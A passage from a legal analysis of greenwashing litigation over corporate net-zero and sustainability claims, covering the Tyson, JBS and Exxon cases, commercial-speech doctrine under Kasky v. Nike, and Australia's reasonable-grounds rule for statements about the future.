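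Tyson also argued that its case differed from Coca-Cola's because Coca-Cola's target was for 2025 and its own was for 2050. Becker thought the later date did not matter, because the question was whether Tyson was taking realistic steps to meet its target by the date it had advertised.

I would qualify this only as a matter of evidence.

A company that has done little by 2025 toward a 2025 target almost certainly never meant to reach it, while one that has done little toward a 2050 target may still plan to act.

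Finally, Tyson argued that technology might improve enough over 25 years to make the target achievable. EWG had alleged that neither existing nor foreseeable technology could do this, and Becker had to accept that allegation as true at that stage. She also found it plausible that a consumer who hears "net zero by 2050" expects a realistic plan based on current technology. If so, Tyson could mislead people by not telling them that no such plan was possible.

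Tyson and EWG settled in November 2025, after the case had moved into discovery. EWG and Tyson Foods' *Settlement Agreement and General Release* (2025) bars Tyson for five years from publicly claiming that it has a net-zero ambition or is working toward net zero, unless an expert acceptable to both sides verifies the claim. Similar terms cover "climate-smart" beef. Tyson had 40 days to take down its existing claims. It can still make any statement that reporting laws require.

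The expert has to find a reasonable probability that the goal is achievable in practice. Tyson must also show that it has taken, is taking or will take adequate steps to reach the goal. The words "will take" make this requirement more lenient than Becker's reasoning, since a credible plan for later action might be enough.

Tyson denied EWG's allegations and said it had invested more than $65 million in reducing emissions from its beef. It settled only to avoid further legal costs, according to Leatherbiz's *Tyson withdraws net zero pledge from marketing* (2025), which cited Reuters. The agreement bars either side from saying that the settlement proved it right about whether Tyson's claims were misleading. EWG must also return or destroy any confidential documents it obtained from Tyson, so the public is unlikely to learn what they showed about the company's intentions.

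### From "never intended" to "no realistic plan"

The Court of Appeals asked whether Coca-Cola meant to pursue its targets, while Becker asked whether Tyson had a realistic way of reaching its own. Someone can pass the first test and fail the second, like a runner who sincerely expects to win a marathon but trains only once a week.

Becker linked the two by reasoning that Tyson could not be serious about a target that was impossible to meet. This reasoning holds only if Tyson knew the target was impossible. People often intend to do things that turn out to be impossible, though not things they already believe can't be done. If Tyson's managers believed that better technology would arrive in time, they may have been sincere but too optimistic.

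The Coca-Cola ruling already had some of this ambiguity. The court's imaginary husband neither meant to diet nor took steps that could have worked, so the court did not have to say which mattered more. A husband who ate salad every day but badly misjudged the calories in the dressing would be a harder case, and Tyson argued in effect that it was more like this second husband.

The Tyson order makes more sense as a ruling about a different implied fact, that a company advertising a net-zero target has a realistic plan to meet it. The claim is then false if no such plan exists, whatever the company intends. The District's statute supports this reading because it covers misleading omissions and does not require dishonesty. But the reading depends on consumers understanding a target that way. EWG alleged that they do, and the case settled before EWG had to prove it.

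The distinction matters most outside the District. A plaintiff suing for fraud generally has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true, so the lack of a realistic plan would be evidence of fraud but would not prove it alone. Some legal systems avoid this problem by requiring companies to have grounds for their statements about the future.

### How a plaintiff could prove what a company intended

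Bowen admitted that it is very difficult to prove what someone was thinking at a particular time, but the lender in *Edgington* had unusually good evidence. All the directors had attended the board meeting where they adopted the circular and discussed the company's finances. The company owed £5,000 to its bankers and £5,000 on a second mortgage, and it risked having to repay its £21,500 main mortgage at once if it missed an instalment. Under cross-examination, the directors hardly denied that they needed much of the loan to pay debts.

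In a climate case, the equivalent evidence would be board minutes, budgets, emissions forecasts and internal emails. A company would have a hard time explaining why it had advertised a 2030 target if its budget through 2030 contained no money for the cuts. An email from an engineer who thinks the target is hopeless would be weaker evidence, because the company might still be trying to meet it.

Plaintiffs rarely have such documents before discovery, so they have to infer intention from what a company does in public. Earth Island cited Coca-Cola's history of missing its sustainability goals. This is fairly weak evidence, because a company can miss goals through bad planning or bad luck. EWG's allegation that Tyson did not know its own emissions seems stronger, although a company that has only just set a target may need time to measure them.

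It is also unclear whose intention counts. The sustainability staff at a large company may sincerely intend to meet a target that the finance department has never agreed to fund. The *Edgington* court did not face this problem, because the directors who issued the circular also controlled the money. Neither D.C. ruling resolved it.

A company may sincerely adopt a target and quietly give up on it a few years later. If it then leaves the pledge on its website, it is in much the same position as someone who repeats a promise he no longer intends to keep.

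### Whether the rule discourages ambitious targets

Business groups objected to this kind of liability during the Coca-Cola appeal. The National Association of Manufacturers (2023) argued that aspirations are not facts and that Earth Island was using the lawsuit to try to change plastics policy. It also argued that the public benefits when companies express commitment to environmental and social causes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and Consumer Brands Association warned that companies would say less about sustainability. Even a company that expected to win might stay silent to avoid the cost of a suit and the risk of a mistaken verdict.

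*Edgington* largely answers the point about facts, because a company's present intention is one.

The policy objection is stronger against Earth Island's claim that Coca-Cola may not call itself sustainable while selling drinks in plastic bottles than against its claim that the company was not pursuing its own recycling targets. The first claim requires a court to judge how much plastic is too much, which is normally a question for legislators, while a court can decide the second by holding the company to a standard it chose itself.

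The Court of Appeals held that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. It acknowledged that companies have a right to discuss public issues truthfully, and said that if Earth Island won, a court would have to take care not to restrict that right.

Whether the rule discourages ambitious targets depends on which test a court applies. If the test is intention, a company can set any target it means to pursue, however difficult. If the test is a realistic plan, a harder target is riskier because it leaves a wider gap between what the company is doing and what it would need to do. A company that promises a 10% cut using equipment it already owns faces little risk, but one that promises net zero before it knows how to get there could face a suit like EWG's, even though one purpose of such targets is to push companies to find methods they don't yet have.

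Companies can reduce this risk by being candid. Becker's reasoning rested partly on what Tyson had left out, so a company that says its target depends on technology that does not yet exist would be harder to sue. The pledge would be a less impressive advertisement, but that seems a reasonable trade for not misleading people. A candid company might still have to pay to defend a suit, however, and it is hard to measure how many companies stay silent for that reason, because unannounced targets leave no public record.

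The Tyson settlement gives the business groups' argument some support. It restricts what Tyson says about its emissions but does not require the company to reduce them. Tyson can comply by saying nothing about net zero for five years. Consumers would then no longer see a promise that may have been empty, but they would also lose a public target they could hold the company to.

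## "Goal" or "commitment": one net-zero pledge before three bodies

JBS, a Brazil-based company and the world's largest meat producer, faced much the same accusation as Tyson but kept its target. Under a settlement with New York, its American subsidiary may keep advertising net zero by 2040 as long as it calls this a "goal" and not a "pledge" or "commitment". The advertising industry's own reviewers had already objected to the claim, and a court in the District of Columbia is now considering it. The three proceedings involve the same company and target, so comparing them gives some idea of how much the outcome depends on the wording and how much on who is judging it. The comparison is imperfect because JBS changed its wording along the way.

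### How the pledge changed

In March 2021 JBS announced a "commitment to achieve net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2040". The title page of its sustainability website read "JBS is committing to be net zero by 2040". That April JBS ran a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* that said, "Bacon, chicken wings and steak with net zero emissions. It's possible." In the advertisement, JBS admitted that the target would be a challenge, but added, "Anything less is not an option."

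JBS softened some of this language after the industry reviewers objected in 2023, changing "commitment to achieve" to "ambition to achieve". In January 2025 its chief sustainability officer, Jason Weller, told Reuters that the pledge was "never a promise". The company quickly disowned the remark and said its climate ambitions had not changed. The settlement that October required the word "goal", but Food Dive reported shortly afterwards that the company's site was using "ambition".

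The older wording remained in some places. In its complaint in the District of Columbia case, the environmental nonprofit Mighty Earth (2025) says that the March 2021 announcement was still on the company's website in September 2025. A page that JBS had paid for on the *Washington Post*'s site also called the commitment "realistic and achievable".

### The advertising industry's reviewers

The American advertising industry set up the National Advertising Division and its appeal body, the National Advertising Review Board, in 1971 to police itself. The two bodies can recommend changes to a company's advertising but can't order them. The Institute for Agriculture & Trade Policy, a nonprofit, challenged the JBS claims before the Division, which explained its reasoning in *JBS USA Holdings, Inc. Net Zero 2040* (2023).

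The Division requires an advertiser to have a reasonable basis for every message its advertising conveys, even those it did not intend. JBS therefore had to support its claims, whereas in court the plaintiff has to show that a claim misleads.

JBS argued that it had only stated a goal. The Division accepted that consumers know aspirations can fail, but it thought they would still take the pledge to mean that JBS had a plan and was carrying it out. JBS's website added to this impression with a section on how the company would reach net zero, which promised, among other things, a 30% cut in Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 2030. These details made the pledge look better planned, so JBS needed more evidence to support it.

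By December 2021, nine months after announcing the target, JBS had hired the consultancy Carbon Trust to measure its emissions and help set targets. It was also paying for research at several universities, had agreed to use a feed additive that reduces methane from cattle, and had issued a $1 billion bond linked to its climate goals. The Division called this a "significant preliminary investment", but thought JBS was still learning how it might reach the target. Carbon Trust had not finished measuring the company's emissions, so JBS did not yet know the amount of emissions it had committed to eliminate.

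Other companies had passed the same test. The paper maker Georgia-Pacific could advertise its goal of planting two million trees by the end of 2021 because it showed it was carrying out plans to do so. The restaurant chain Chipotle could say it was helping farmers become "more organic" and "less carbon emitting" because any substantial progress would support such a claim. A net-zero claim is harder to support because it specifies an end point, and a company can make real progress without having a way to reach it.

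The Division also objected to the claim that the Science Based Targets initiative had "recognized" JBS's commitment. The claim was literally true, and JBS said the initiative had supplied the wording. But JBS had only signed a letter saying it would develop targets and submit them for approval within 24 months. The claim was a half-truth because readers would probably think the initiative had already approved JBS's strategy.

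JBS appealed, arguing that nobody would expect a company to have a specific plan for a target 17 years away. The review board disagreed in May 2023 (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Review Board Recommends JBS Discontinue 'Net Zero' Emissions by 2040*, 2023). It thought claims such as "JBS is committing to be net zero by 2040" implied a documented plan that someone had evaluated and found reasonably likely to succeed, while JBS was still in the "exploratory stage".

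The board did allow one sentence, saying that achieving "our goal of net zero by 2040 will be a challenge", if JBS dropped "Anything less is not an option". So it apparently saw some difference between a commitment and a goal that might prove too difficult.

JBS said it would comply, although it disagreed about how consumers understood its claims. In September 2023, its chief executive repeated the net-zero claims at a *New York Times* climate event, according to a timeline by Mighty Earth (2024). The Institute complained to the board that JBS had not changed enough (Mon, Singer and Chun, *NY Attorney General Sues JBS Over Greenwashing*, 2024). The board agreed. It acknowledged the steps JBS had taken but concluded that the company should remove the modified claims too, according to Keller and Heckman's *JBS USA Settles NY AG "Net Zero" Challenge* (2025).

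### The New York suit

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued JBS in February 2024 under the state's consumer protection laws. She alleged that JBS had no viable plan to reach net zero, that the target was not feasible, and that the company planned to produce more meat, which would increase its emissions. JBS had suggested that it could offset its emissions with farming methods that store carbon in soil, but the complaint cited studies finding that these methods store little carbon, according to Shearman & Sterling's *New York Attorney General Sues Beef Processing Company In “Greenwashing” Complaint* (2024).

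Judge Andrew Borrok dismissed the suit at a hearing on January 10, 2025, and gave the attorney general 90 days to file an amended complaint. He ruled from the bench, so his reasons have to be taken from what he said during the argument.

Kelley Drye's *NY Court Stalls JBS Greenwashing Suit* reports that the judge accepted one of the attorney general's main points, that promising a result without a plan can amount to fraud. But he thought JBS was making an effort. "You're doing stuff," he said, and the company's lawyers described its spending, its work with experts and the bond. He also noted that JBS had switched from "commitment" to "ambition" and said words such as "ambition" and "goal" do not express a promise. Gordon and Caliendo (2025), in *New York Court Dismisses Suit Against JBS*, add that JBS made the change before the attorney general sued. They report that the judge thought she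 had not adequately alleged that JBS lacked either a plan or the intention to reach its target.

The ruling was narrower than these remarks. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *People v. JBS USA Food Co*, Borrok wanted a clearer explanation of why a New York court had jurisdiction over JBS USA, which is based in Colorado. He also suggested that the complaint should better explain how JBS had broken the law after it changed its wording. He did not hold that a company can never be liable for a claim about an "ambition".

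Borrok's view of the evidence seems generous to JBS. A company can spend money on a goal before it has a plan to reach it, and the industry reviewers, who had looked at much the same spending, concluded that JBS did not yet have a plan. A month after Borrok's ruling, a D.C. judge declined to accept Tyson's spending as an answer to a similar allegation.

### The settlement

The attorney general continued to investigate after the dismissal, issuing a subpoena in February 2025. JBS handed over documents on eight occasions. Her office concluded that JBS had announced its target without first making a detailed plan or assessing whether it could afford one. JBS neither admitted nor denied this. The state prepared an amended complaint but never filed it, and the two sides settled on October 31, the day it was due.

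JBS agreed to revise the net-zero statements aimed at consumers on its American websites. It must describe net zero by 2040 as a "goal", and if it says it is "taking steps", it must name them. It will also review its statements every year for three years. JBS will pay $1.1 million to a soil program at Cornell University, and the attorney general agreed that this was not a fine. The company does not have to revise its old sustainability reports, according to Kelley Drye's *JBS Settles NY AG Greenwashing Suit for $1.1 Million*.

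Advertising Law Updates' *New York Attorney General Obtains $1.1 Million Settlement* calls these terms quite narrow, which it finds unsurprising because the state had lost in court. JBS can keep advertising the target without showing that it has a plan. The court loss probably did weaken the state's bargaining position. Tyson, which had lost its motion to dismiss, accepted much stricter limits on its net-zero claims.

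But the dismissal can't be the whole explanation. The settlement indicates that the attorney general's office had suggested the word "goal" in an email in July 2024, six months before the hearing. This suggests that the state was willing to accept that word before any judge had criticized its case. The email isn't public and may have been part of settlement talks, so it doesn't show what the office thought the law required.

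### The District of Columbia suit

Mighty Earth sued JBS USA in the D.C. Superior Court in September 2025, about a month before the New York settlement. Like Earth Island and the Environmental Working Group, it sued under the District's consumer statute.

Mighty Earth's complaint relies less on the difference between a goal and a commitment. JBS reported in November 2023 that Scope 3 accounted for 97% of its emissions, mostly from its supply chain, including methane from cattle. Its interim 2030 target covers only Scopes 1 and 2, the other 3%, so a 30% cut there would reduce total emissions by about 0.9%. Mighty Earth cites a similar estimate from the NewClimate Institute, a research group, that the company's 2030 targets would have an effect of about 1%, "if interpreted generously".

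Even that small cut could disappear if JBS produces more meat. According to the complaint, JBS measures its progress by *emissions intensity*, the emissions per unit of meat. If intensity falls by 30% while production rises by 50%, total emissions rise by 5%. Mighty Earth says JBS is planning new plants in Nigeria and Vietnam.

JBS moved the case to federal court and asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that Mighty Earth lacked standing there. Mighty Earth agreed, but said it could still sue in the District's own courts. In March 2026 the federal judge sent the case back, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Mighty Earth v. JBS USA Food Co* (2025). If JBS had succeeded, other companies could have used the same maneuver to escape suits under the District's unusually broad rule on who can sue.

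JBS then invoked the District's anti-SLAPP law. *SLAPP* stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation", a suit meant to silence people who speak on public issues. For example, a property developer might sue residents who criticize its project, knowing they can't afford to defend themselves. Anti-SLAPP laws let the people sued ask a judge to end such a case early. Here JBS, a large company, used the law against a nonprofit, arguing in effect that the suit attacked the company's speech on a public issue.

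The court denied the motion on September 10, 2026. The District's law does not protect a seller's "representations of fact" if the seller makes them to promote its goods or services and aims them at customers. The court found that most of the challenged statements fit that description. It held that the rest, which concerned bonds JBS had linked to its climate targets, were also unprotected because they mainly served the company's commercial interests.

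This ruling decided only whether the anti-SLAPP law protected JBS from the suit. The court did not find that the statements were false or misleading, or that Mighty Earth had a strong case. The D.C. Court of Appeals' *Siemens Industry, Inc. v. GPEC, LLC* (2026) describes a business dispute in which a trial judge denied an anti-SLAPP motion but still granted an ordinary motion to dismiss. However, JBS has said since about 2022 that it was expressing an aspiration, and it will be harder to argue that the statements contain no facts now that a judge has treated most of them as factual.

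Anti-SLAPP laws can help companies in other circumstances. Byron Allen's media companies sued McDonald's in California in 2023, arguing that its goal of spending more with diverse-owned media was an enforceable promise. McDonald's defeated the suit with an anti-SLAPP motion, according to *Court SLAPPs Down Byron Allen’s Suit Claiming Fraud and Racism by McDonald’s*, an announcement by McDonald's lawyers at Hueston Hennigan. The difference may be that JBS was addressing people who might buy its meat, while McDonald's was describing advertising it would buy. A net-zero pledge made only in a submission to a government consultation would probably be easier to protect than one on a product page.

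### Why the results differed

The change in wording explains less than the New York case suggests, because the review board probably saw much the same softened claims as Judge Borrok and still wanted JBS to remove them.

The burden of proof explains more. JBS had to show the industry reviewers that it had a plan, while the New York attorney general had to allege convincingly that it had none. The record showed plenty of spending and research but no finished plan. A company that has to support its claim loses on that record, and a plaintiff who has to show that the company was making no serious effort may lose on it too.

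Borrok may have required too much proof. He spoke in terms of fraud, but New York's highest court held in 1995 that plaintiffs suing under the state's main consumer protection law don't need to prove intent to deceive. So a company could break that law by giving people the wrong impression of its plans, even if it sincerely hoped to reach the target.

Mighty Earth has another advantage because its main allegation does not depend on whether JBS called net zero a "goal" or a "commitment." A reader who sees "our ambition is net zero by 2040" may understand that JBS could fail, but is unlikely to guess that its interim targets leave out 97% of its emissions. The District's law covers misleading omissions, so calling net zero a goal would not answer this allegation. JBS would have to disclose what the targets leave out.

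No court has yet decided whether "net zero by 2040" misled anyone. Only the industry reviewers assessed the claims against the evidence, and they cannot enforce their decisions.

### Whether readers notice the difference

In everyday speech, a borrower who commits to repaying a loan by June gives the lender more assurance than one who says that is a goal. JBS seems to think the difference matters, since it softened its advertising under pressure and then disowned Weller's remark that the pledge was never a promise. The oil company TotalEnergies has also relied on the word "ambition" in a French case.

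The Science Based Targets initiative uses the words almost the other way around. As JBS explained to the National Advertising Division, a company with a "commitment" has only said that it will develop targets, while one with "targets" has a defined pathway that the initiative has checked. A specialist might therefore read "commitment" as the more modest claim.

There is very little evidence on how ordinary readers understand the words. Neither side gave the Division a consumer survey, so it relied on its own expertise. Borrok also seems to have relied on his own reading. Mighty Earth cites a 2024 survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 43% of respondents said they were trying to reduce their effect on the climate by buying food they thought was more sustainable. The survey helps show that consumers care about such claims, but it doesn't show what they think a "goal" is.

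A survey could test this cheaply by showing two groups the same JBS web page, with "goal" in one version and "commitment" in the other. Respondents would say whether the company was sure to succeed, whether it had a plan and how much of its emissions the plan covered. People would probably think a goal less certain than a commitment, but they might be just as likely to assume with either word that JBS had a plan. If so, the New York settlement corrected the less important impression, since the attorney general had sued over the missing plan.

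## Corporate image and product advertising: whether the statement helped to sell something

A company can also argue that consumer law does not cover its pledge, whatever readers took it to mean, because the pledge described the company and not anything it sells. Companies often raise this argument together with puffery, but it can apply even to a precise, false statement if the law covers only sales. Suppose an oil company falsely announced that it had planted a million trees. That figure is too specific to be puffery, but the company could still argue that it doesn't sell trees and that the announcement didn't mention its gasoline.

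This defense succeeded against New York City, which sued Exxon Mobil and other oil companies over their green advertising. It has so far failed against Massachusetts and Connecticut, which sued Exxon over similar claims.

### New York City's suit

The City first sued five oil companies for damage caused by global warming, but in April 2021 a federal appeals court held that federal law blocked those claims. About three weeks later, the City sued Exxon, Shell, BP and their trade association over their advertising instead.

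Some of the City's claims were about gasoline. Exxon, for example, said one of its Synergy fuels would help drivers "reduce emissions and burn cleaner". The City's other claims were about the companies' image. It alleged that they advertised wind, solar and biofuel projects heavily while spending very little on them compared with oil and gas.

Judge Anar Rathod Patel dismissed both sets of claims in *The City of New York vs. Exxon Mobil Corp. et al* (2025). The image claims failed because the City's law covers only statements "made in connection with the sale" of consumer goods or services. The City had not alleged that the companies sold wind power, hydrogen or biofuels to New Yorkers. They did sell gasoline there, but the image advertisements didn't mention it. For this reason, the law didn't cover statements such as Exxon's support for "the ambition to achieve net-zero emissions by 2050".

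The City replied that the advertisements worked together, over time and across many platforms, to get people to buy gasoline, and that the law covers statements that mislead "indirectly". Patel thought even an indirectly misleading statement must have some connection with a sale, because otherwise the law would cover anything a company said about its brand, and the requirement of a connection would mean nothing.

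That is a fair reading of the text, but under this ruling an oil company that advertises its wind farms to motorists is, oddly, legally safer if the advertisement doesn't mention gasoline. The company presumably still hopes the advertisement will make motorists think better of the brand and buy its gasoline.

The gasoline claims did concern a sale, so they failed for other reasons. The City alleged both that New Yorkers know and care that fossil fuels cause climate change and that the companies misled them by not mentioning it. Patel said the City could not "have it both ways". Some of the quotations also looked different in context. For example, the City objected that Shell had linked not using its premium fuel to "higher emissions", but the full passage was about engine wear. The judge also held that slogans such as "Our Best Fuel Ever" and "take you further" were puffery.

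An appeals court affirmed the dismissal on October 8, 2026. The City had wanted the courts to apply an older New York test, which protects "the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous" as well as reasonable consumers. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *City of New York v. Exxon Mobil Corp*, the appeals court thought the choice of test made no difference, because "not even the least sophisticated consumer" would expect to drive on gasoline without producing significant emissions.

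The City also argued on appeal that the companies should have said how much their improved fuels reduced emissions. The court was not persuaded, though this argument seems better than the City's original one, because a driver can know that gasoline pollutes and still overestimate how much an additive reduces that pollution.

Bloomberg Law's *NYC's Oil Deception Case Hinges on Reading of Ad Law* (2026) reported that a loss on appeal could make claims about corporate image very hard to bring. That is probably right for suits under the City's law. But New York State's own consumer law prohibits deceptive acts "in the conduct of any business, trade or commerce." That prohibition does not mention a sale, so the state attorney general could still try to use it against image advertising.

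### Massachusetts and Connecticut

Exxon also told the Massachusetts court that its green statements were not connected to a sale. The court let the claims proceed in June 2021 because the state's law extends to commerce "directly or indirectly affecting the people of this commonwealth". Husselbee recounts that Exxon had described the statements as "truthful at best and mere puffery at worst". The judge thought the puffery question depended on evidence and left it open. Proving the statements literally true would not resolve the issue either, because a half-truth can be unlawful.

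A lawyer writing on JD Supra was persuaded that judges can almost never decide on a motion to dismiss whether a statement is puffery. Patel did so for the fuel slogans less than four years later.

The two suits challenged advertising for some of the same products. *Commonwealth of Massachusetts vs. Exxon Mobil Corporation* (2021) lists claims about the environmental benefits of Synergy gasoline, and the Massachusetts Superior Court would not rule out that they could mislead a reasonable consumer. The sale requirement can't explain the different outcomes, because a gasoline advertisement is connected with a sale under either law. New York City had weakened its case by stressing how much consumers already knew. The two judges also seem to have disagreed about how much they could decide before seeing any evidence.

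The Climate Litigation Database's entries for *Commonwealth v. Exxon Mobil Corp*, which run to April 2026, show no trial date for the Massachusetts case. *Judge May Curb Exxon Questions In Mass. Greenwash Case* (Muyskens, 2026) reports that in May the parties were arguing over what Exxon could ask in a deposition of the attorney general's office.

Discovery has already reached some of the work behind Exxon's public statements. In April 2025 the court ordered the consultancy McKinsey to hand over a draft presentation and interview notes from its work for Exxon, which included helping to develop a corporate sustainability framework. The court held that attorney-client privilege did not protect the documents, even though an Exxon lawyer had commented on the draft and the interviews were with Exxon's lawyers. Such documents could help show whether a company regarded its sustainability work as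 a plan or as publicity.

Connecticut's 2020 suit against Exxon includes much older advertising. In *thorough opinion allows CT's greenwashing claims against Exxon to proceed*, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2025) describes allegations about advertorials, advertisements written like opinion articles, that ran in the *New York Times* nearly every Thursday from 1972 to 2001. The state says they included knowingly false claims about climate science, and it also alleges a more recent greenwashing campaign. In November 2025 the court refused to strike the complaint, holding that the federal ruling against New York City's first suit did not block claims about marketing.

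Connecticut's law counts advertising itself as trade, but it doesn't cover everything a speaker says in the hope of selling products. In *Lafferty v. Jones* (2024), a Connecticut appeals court held that the law didn't cover the broadcaster Alex Jones's defamatory claims about the Sandy Hook school shooting, because they never mentioned the products he wanted to sell to his audience. The judge in the Exxon case thought the advertorials were different because they were about the company's products, at least in general terms.

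On this view, an advertisement needs more than a motive to sell something, but it doesn't have to name a product. An oil company's net-zero pledge probably qualifies if it includes Scope 3, since most of those emissions come from customers burning its fuel. A pledge limited to Scopes 1 and 2 mainly concerns the company's own operations and might be easier to compare with Jones's speech.

Exxon also argued that its statements were opinions. Connecticut courts consider whether the setting would lead an audience to expect fact or opinion, which of the two the wording sounds like, and whether anyone could verify the statement. The judge accepted that some of the statements might be opinions but declined to decide this from the complaint alone.

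Calling a statement an opinion might not protect a company from liability anyway. The FTC has long regarded an opinion as actionable if the speaker does not honestly hold it or misrepresents its basis, and the state alleged that Exxon's advertisements contradicted the company's own research.

The judge thought it "fair to be skeptical" that drivers choose Exxon's gasoline because they believe the company is serious about cleaner energy. But the state did not have to show that anyone relied on the advertisements, only that they could influence consumers. Ropes & Gray's *Greenwashing Litigation Trends Update* notes that the court left it to a factfinder to decide whether the advertising would probably mislead a reasonable consumer. The case then moved into discovery, according to *Connecticut Wins Major Ruling Against Exxon, Sending Climate Deception Case Toward Trial* (2025), a press release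 from the Center for Climate Integrity, which campaigns for such suits. Neither state has yet proved that Exxon misled anyone.

### The statutory words side by side

Patel attributed the different results to the statutes and compared New York City's law with those of Massachusetts, Vermont and the District of Columbia. The Connecticut ruling came later.

| Law | Connection with trade that it requires | Claims about the company's image |
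|---|---|---|
| New York City | "made in connection with the sale" or offer of consumer goods or services | Dismissed; affirmed on appeal |
| Massachusetts | "in the conduct of any trade or commerce", including commerce that indirectly affects residents | May proceed (Exxon) |
| Vermont | "in commerce"; no specific consumer transaction needed | May proceed (Exxon) |
| Connecticut | Trade or commerce, which includes "the advertising" of goods and services | May proceed (Exxon) |
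| District of Columbia | A misleading statement of material fact related to the seller's goods or services | May proceed (Coca-Cola) |

The statutes' wording explains the results on corporate image quite well, but it explains much less about the results on puffery. New York City's law prohibits "exaggeration, innuendo, or ambiguity" that tends to deceive people about a material fact, which is close to the language that makes vague claims easier to challenge under the District's law. Patel still accepted the puffery defense, so a plaintiff who sues under a broad statute can still get a judge who readily dismisses slogans.

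### The First Amendment argument

Even if a consumer law covers a statement, the First Amendment might protect it. The companies begin by arguing that climate policy is a public question and that the Constitution gives speech on public questions its strongest protection. Companies have this protection too, so Exxon is as free to oppose a carbon tax as an environmental group is to support one.

The companies then say their challenged statements are part of this debate. In an appeal under the Massachusetts anti-SLAPP law, Exxon said it had made its statements "to influence policymakers and the public on energy policy", according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Commonwealth v. Exxon Mobil Corp*. The companies therefore conclude that a state cannot punish the statements merely because it considers them misleading. Exxon added that the state could not penalize its omissions either, because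 that would force the company to promote the state's views on climate change.

Courts can accept that climate policy is a public question and that companies may discuss it, but still reject the argument that the advertising is part of that debate. Commercial speech, roughly speech that promotes a sale, gets less protection than political speech, and misleading commercial speech gets none. The Connecticut court said advertisers should not gain immunity for false product information "simply by including references to public issues".

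That court relied partly on *Jordan v. Jewel Food Stores* (7th Cir. 2014), which concerned a supermarket's advertisement congratulating the basketball player Michael Jordan on his career. The advertisement carried the store's branding but mentioned no specific product. The federal appeals court still classed it as commercial speech, because an advertisement can promote a brand without offering a particular product.

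By that reasoning, an oil company's wind-farm advertisement could be commercial speech under the Constitution even though it falls outside New York City's consumer law, because the two legal tests are separate. But much of the same evidence would matter to both. If a marketing plan showed that the company ran the wind campaign to increase gasoline sales, the company would find it harder to argue that the advertisement had no connection with a sale or that it was political speech.

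None of the Exxon cases has settled the constitutional question. The New York courts dismissed the City's suit without reaching it, the Massachusetts court postponed it, and the Connecticut court held only that the First Amendment did not bar the suit at this stage. Anti-SLAPP laws have not given the companies an easier route to dismissal. The highest court in Massachusetts held in 2022 that the state's version does not apply to suits by the attorney general, and Patel reached a similar conclusion about how New York's version applies to government enforcement. In the District, where the nonprofit Mighty Earth is suing JBS over its net-zero claims, the court also denied the company's anti-SLAPP motion.

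### *Kasky v. Nike* and what it leaves open

*Kasky v. Nike* (2002) is the hard case. The Supreme Court of California held that Nike's advertorials and letters to newspaper editors about its labor practices were commercial speech, even though Nike was answering critics of the factories that made its products and so was plainly taking part in a public debate. As Tushnet describes the test, the speaker must be in business, the intended audience must probably include its customers, and the speech must make factual claims about the speaker's operations or products in order to promote sales.

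This can seem unfair to companies, because a critic who made an honest mistake about Nike's factories might have more constitutional protection than Nike would if it made an honest mistake in reply. The usual answer is that a company can check facts about itself much more easily than its critics can. But that is less convincing when the facts concern a distant supplier, as they often do with factory conditions and Scope 3 emissions.

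The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding it. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that courts might have to decide whether to give companies some protection for misstatements about themselves or to presume that companies know the truth. He thought a full factual record would help, but the parties then settled, so the case never produced one. The Connecticut court observed 22 years later that the Supreme Court still had not answered these questions.

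Under *Kasky*, a company's target for its own emissions would probably count as a factual claim about its operations, at least if it implies that the company now intends to act, but a call for a carbon tax would not. Many statements mix factual claims with opinions about policy. In a *New York Times* advertisement, Shell said that reaching net zero worldwide would take supportive government policies and consumers willing to accept lower-carbon options, and it called for new technologies. Most of this is opinion about policy, but a reader might also get the impression that Shell was leading the effort.

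Sustainability reports are hard to classify because companies write them for investors and regulators as well as customers. In its 2021 *Energy and Carbon Summary*, for instance, Exxon claimed that Synergy fuels help consumers improve their gas mileage. A judge could treat that sentence as product advertising and the rest of the report as something else, but it is unclear whether courts will divide documents this way. French law similarly distinguishes between commercial and institutional communication.

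The Massachusetts court looked at the purpose of Exxon's statements and concluded that the company seemed to be trying to influence investors and consumers, not mainly the government. Exxon objected that this made the case depend on its "motive for speaking". The objection has some force, because a company may have several motives for publishing a report. But the *Kasky* test also depends on purpose, and it is hard to see how a court could identify commercial speech without considering purpose.

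Interviews are less like ordinary advertising, since a journalist chooses the questions and decides what to print. But an editor also decides which letters to print, and the *Kasky* court treated Nike's letters as commercial speech. If an executive repeats the company's net-zero target in an interview, that might therefore be commercial speech, but the same executive's answer to a question about climate legislation probably would not be.

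Social media posts often have several audiences. Exxon announced on LinkedIn a plan to cut emissions from its operations by 2025, and readers there could include investors and job applicants as well as drivers. Shell tweeted that it had agreed to buy a company that runs electric-vehicle chargers, which was business news but also promoted Shell's charging network. A court applying *Kasky* would have to decide whether customers were part of the intended audience, and it might need the company's internal plans for the post to find out.

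## Laws that require grounds or a plan for a claim about the future

The advertising industry's reviewers made JBS show what support it had for its net-zero target, and Australian law works similarly. A company that makes a claim about the future needs reasonable grounds for it at the time, and if it can't point to any, the law treats the claim as misleading. Since September 2026, the European Union has gone further by requiring a detailed public plan behind such claims when they are about the environment and aimed at consumers. Under both rules, the main dispute is more about what the company had to support its pledge than about whether the pledge was too vague or hopeful to count.

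### The reasonable-grounds rule

Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce. A plaintiff does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone was misled. Section 18 alone would not help much against a forecast, because nobody can check it yet. Section 4 therefore treats a statement about a *future matter*, such as a promise or a prediction, as misleading if the speaker lacked *reasonable grounds* for making it.

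The speaker has reasonable grounds if the facts it had at the time would have given a reasonable person a basis for the statement. This test is stricter than the American one about present intention, because sincerity is not enough. A manager who honestly believes that the company will halve its emissions, but has only a hunch, lacks reasonable grounds even if the prediction comes true. A court looks at what the company knew when it spoke, although later events may help show how likely the prediction was to come true.

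Section 4 also requires the company to produce evidence first. If it produces none, the court assumes it had no grounds. This makes sense because the company has the budgets and forecasts, and the plaintiff usually doesn't. But once the company produces some evidence, the court weighs it in the ordinary way, and the plaintiff can still lose.

Investors can also sue under the Corporations Act, which covers statements about financial products such as shares. Section 769C has the same rule about reasonable grounds but does not require the company to produce evidence first. A plaintiff who relied on that Act alone would therefore ordinarily have to show that the company lacked reasonable grounds.

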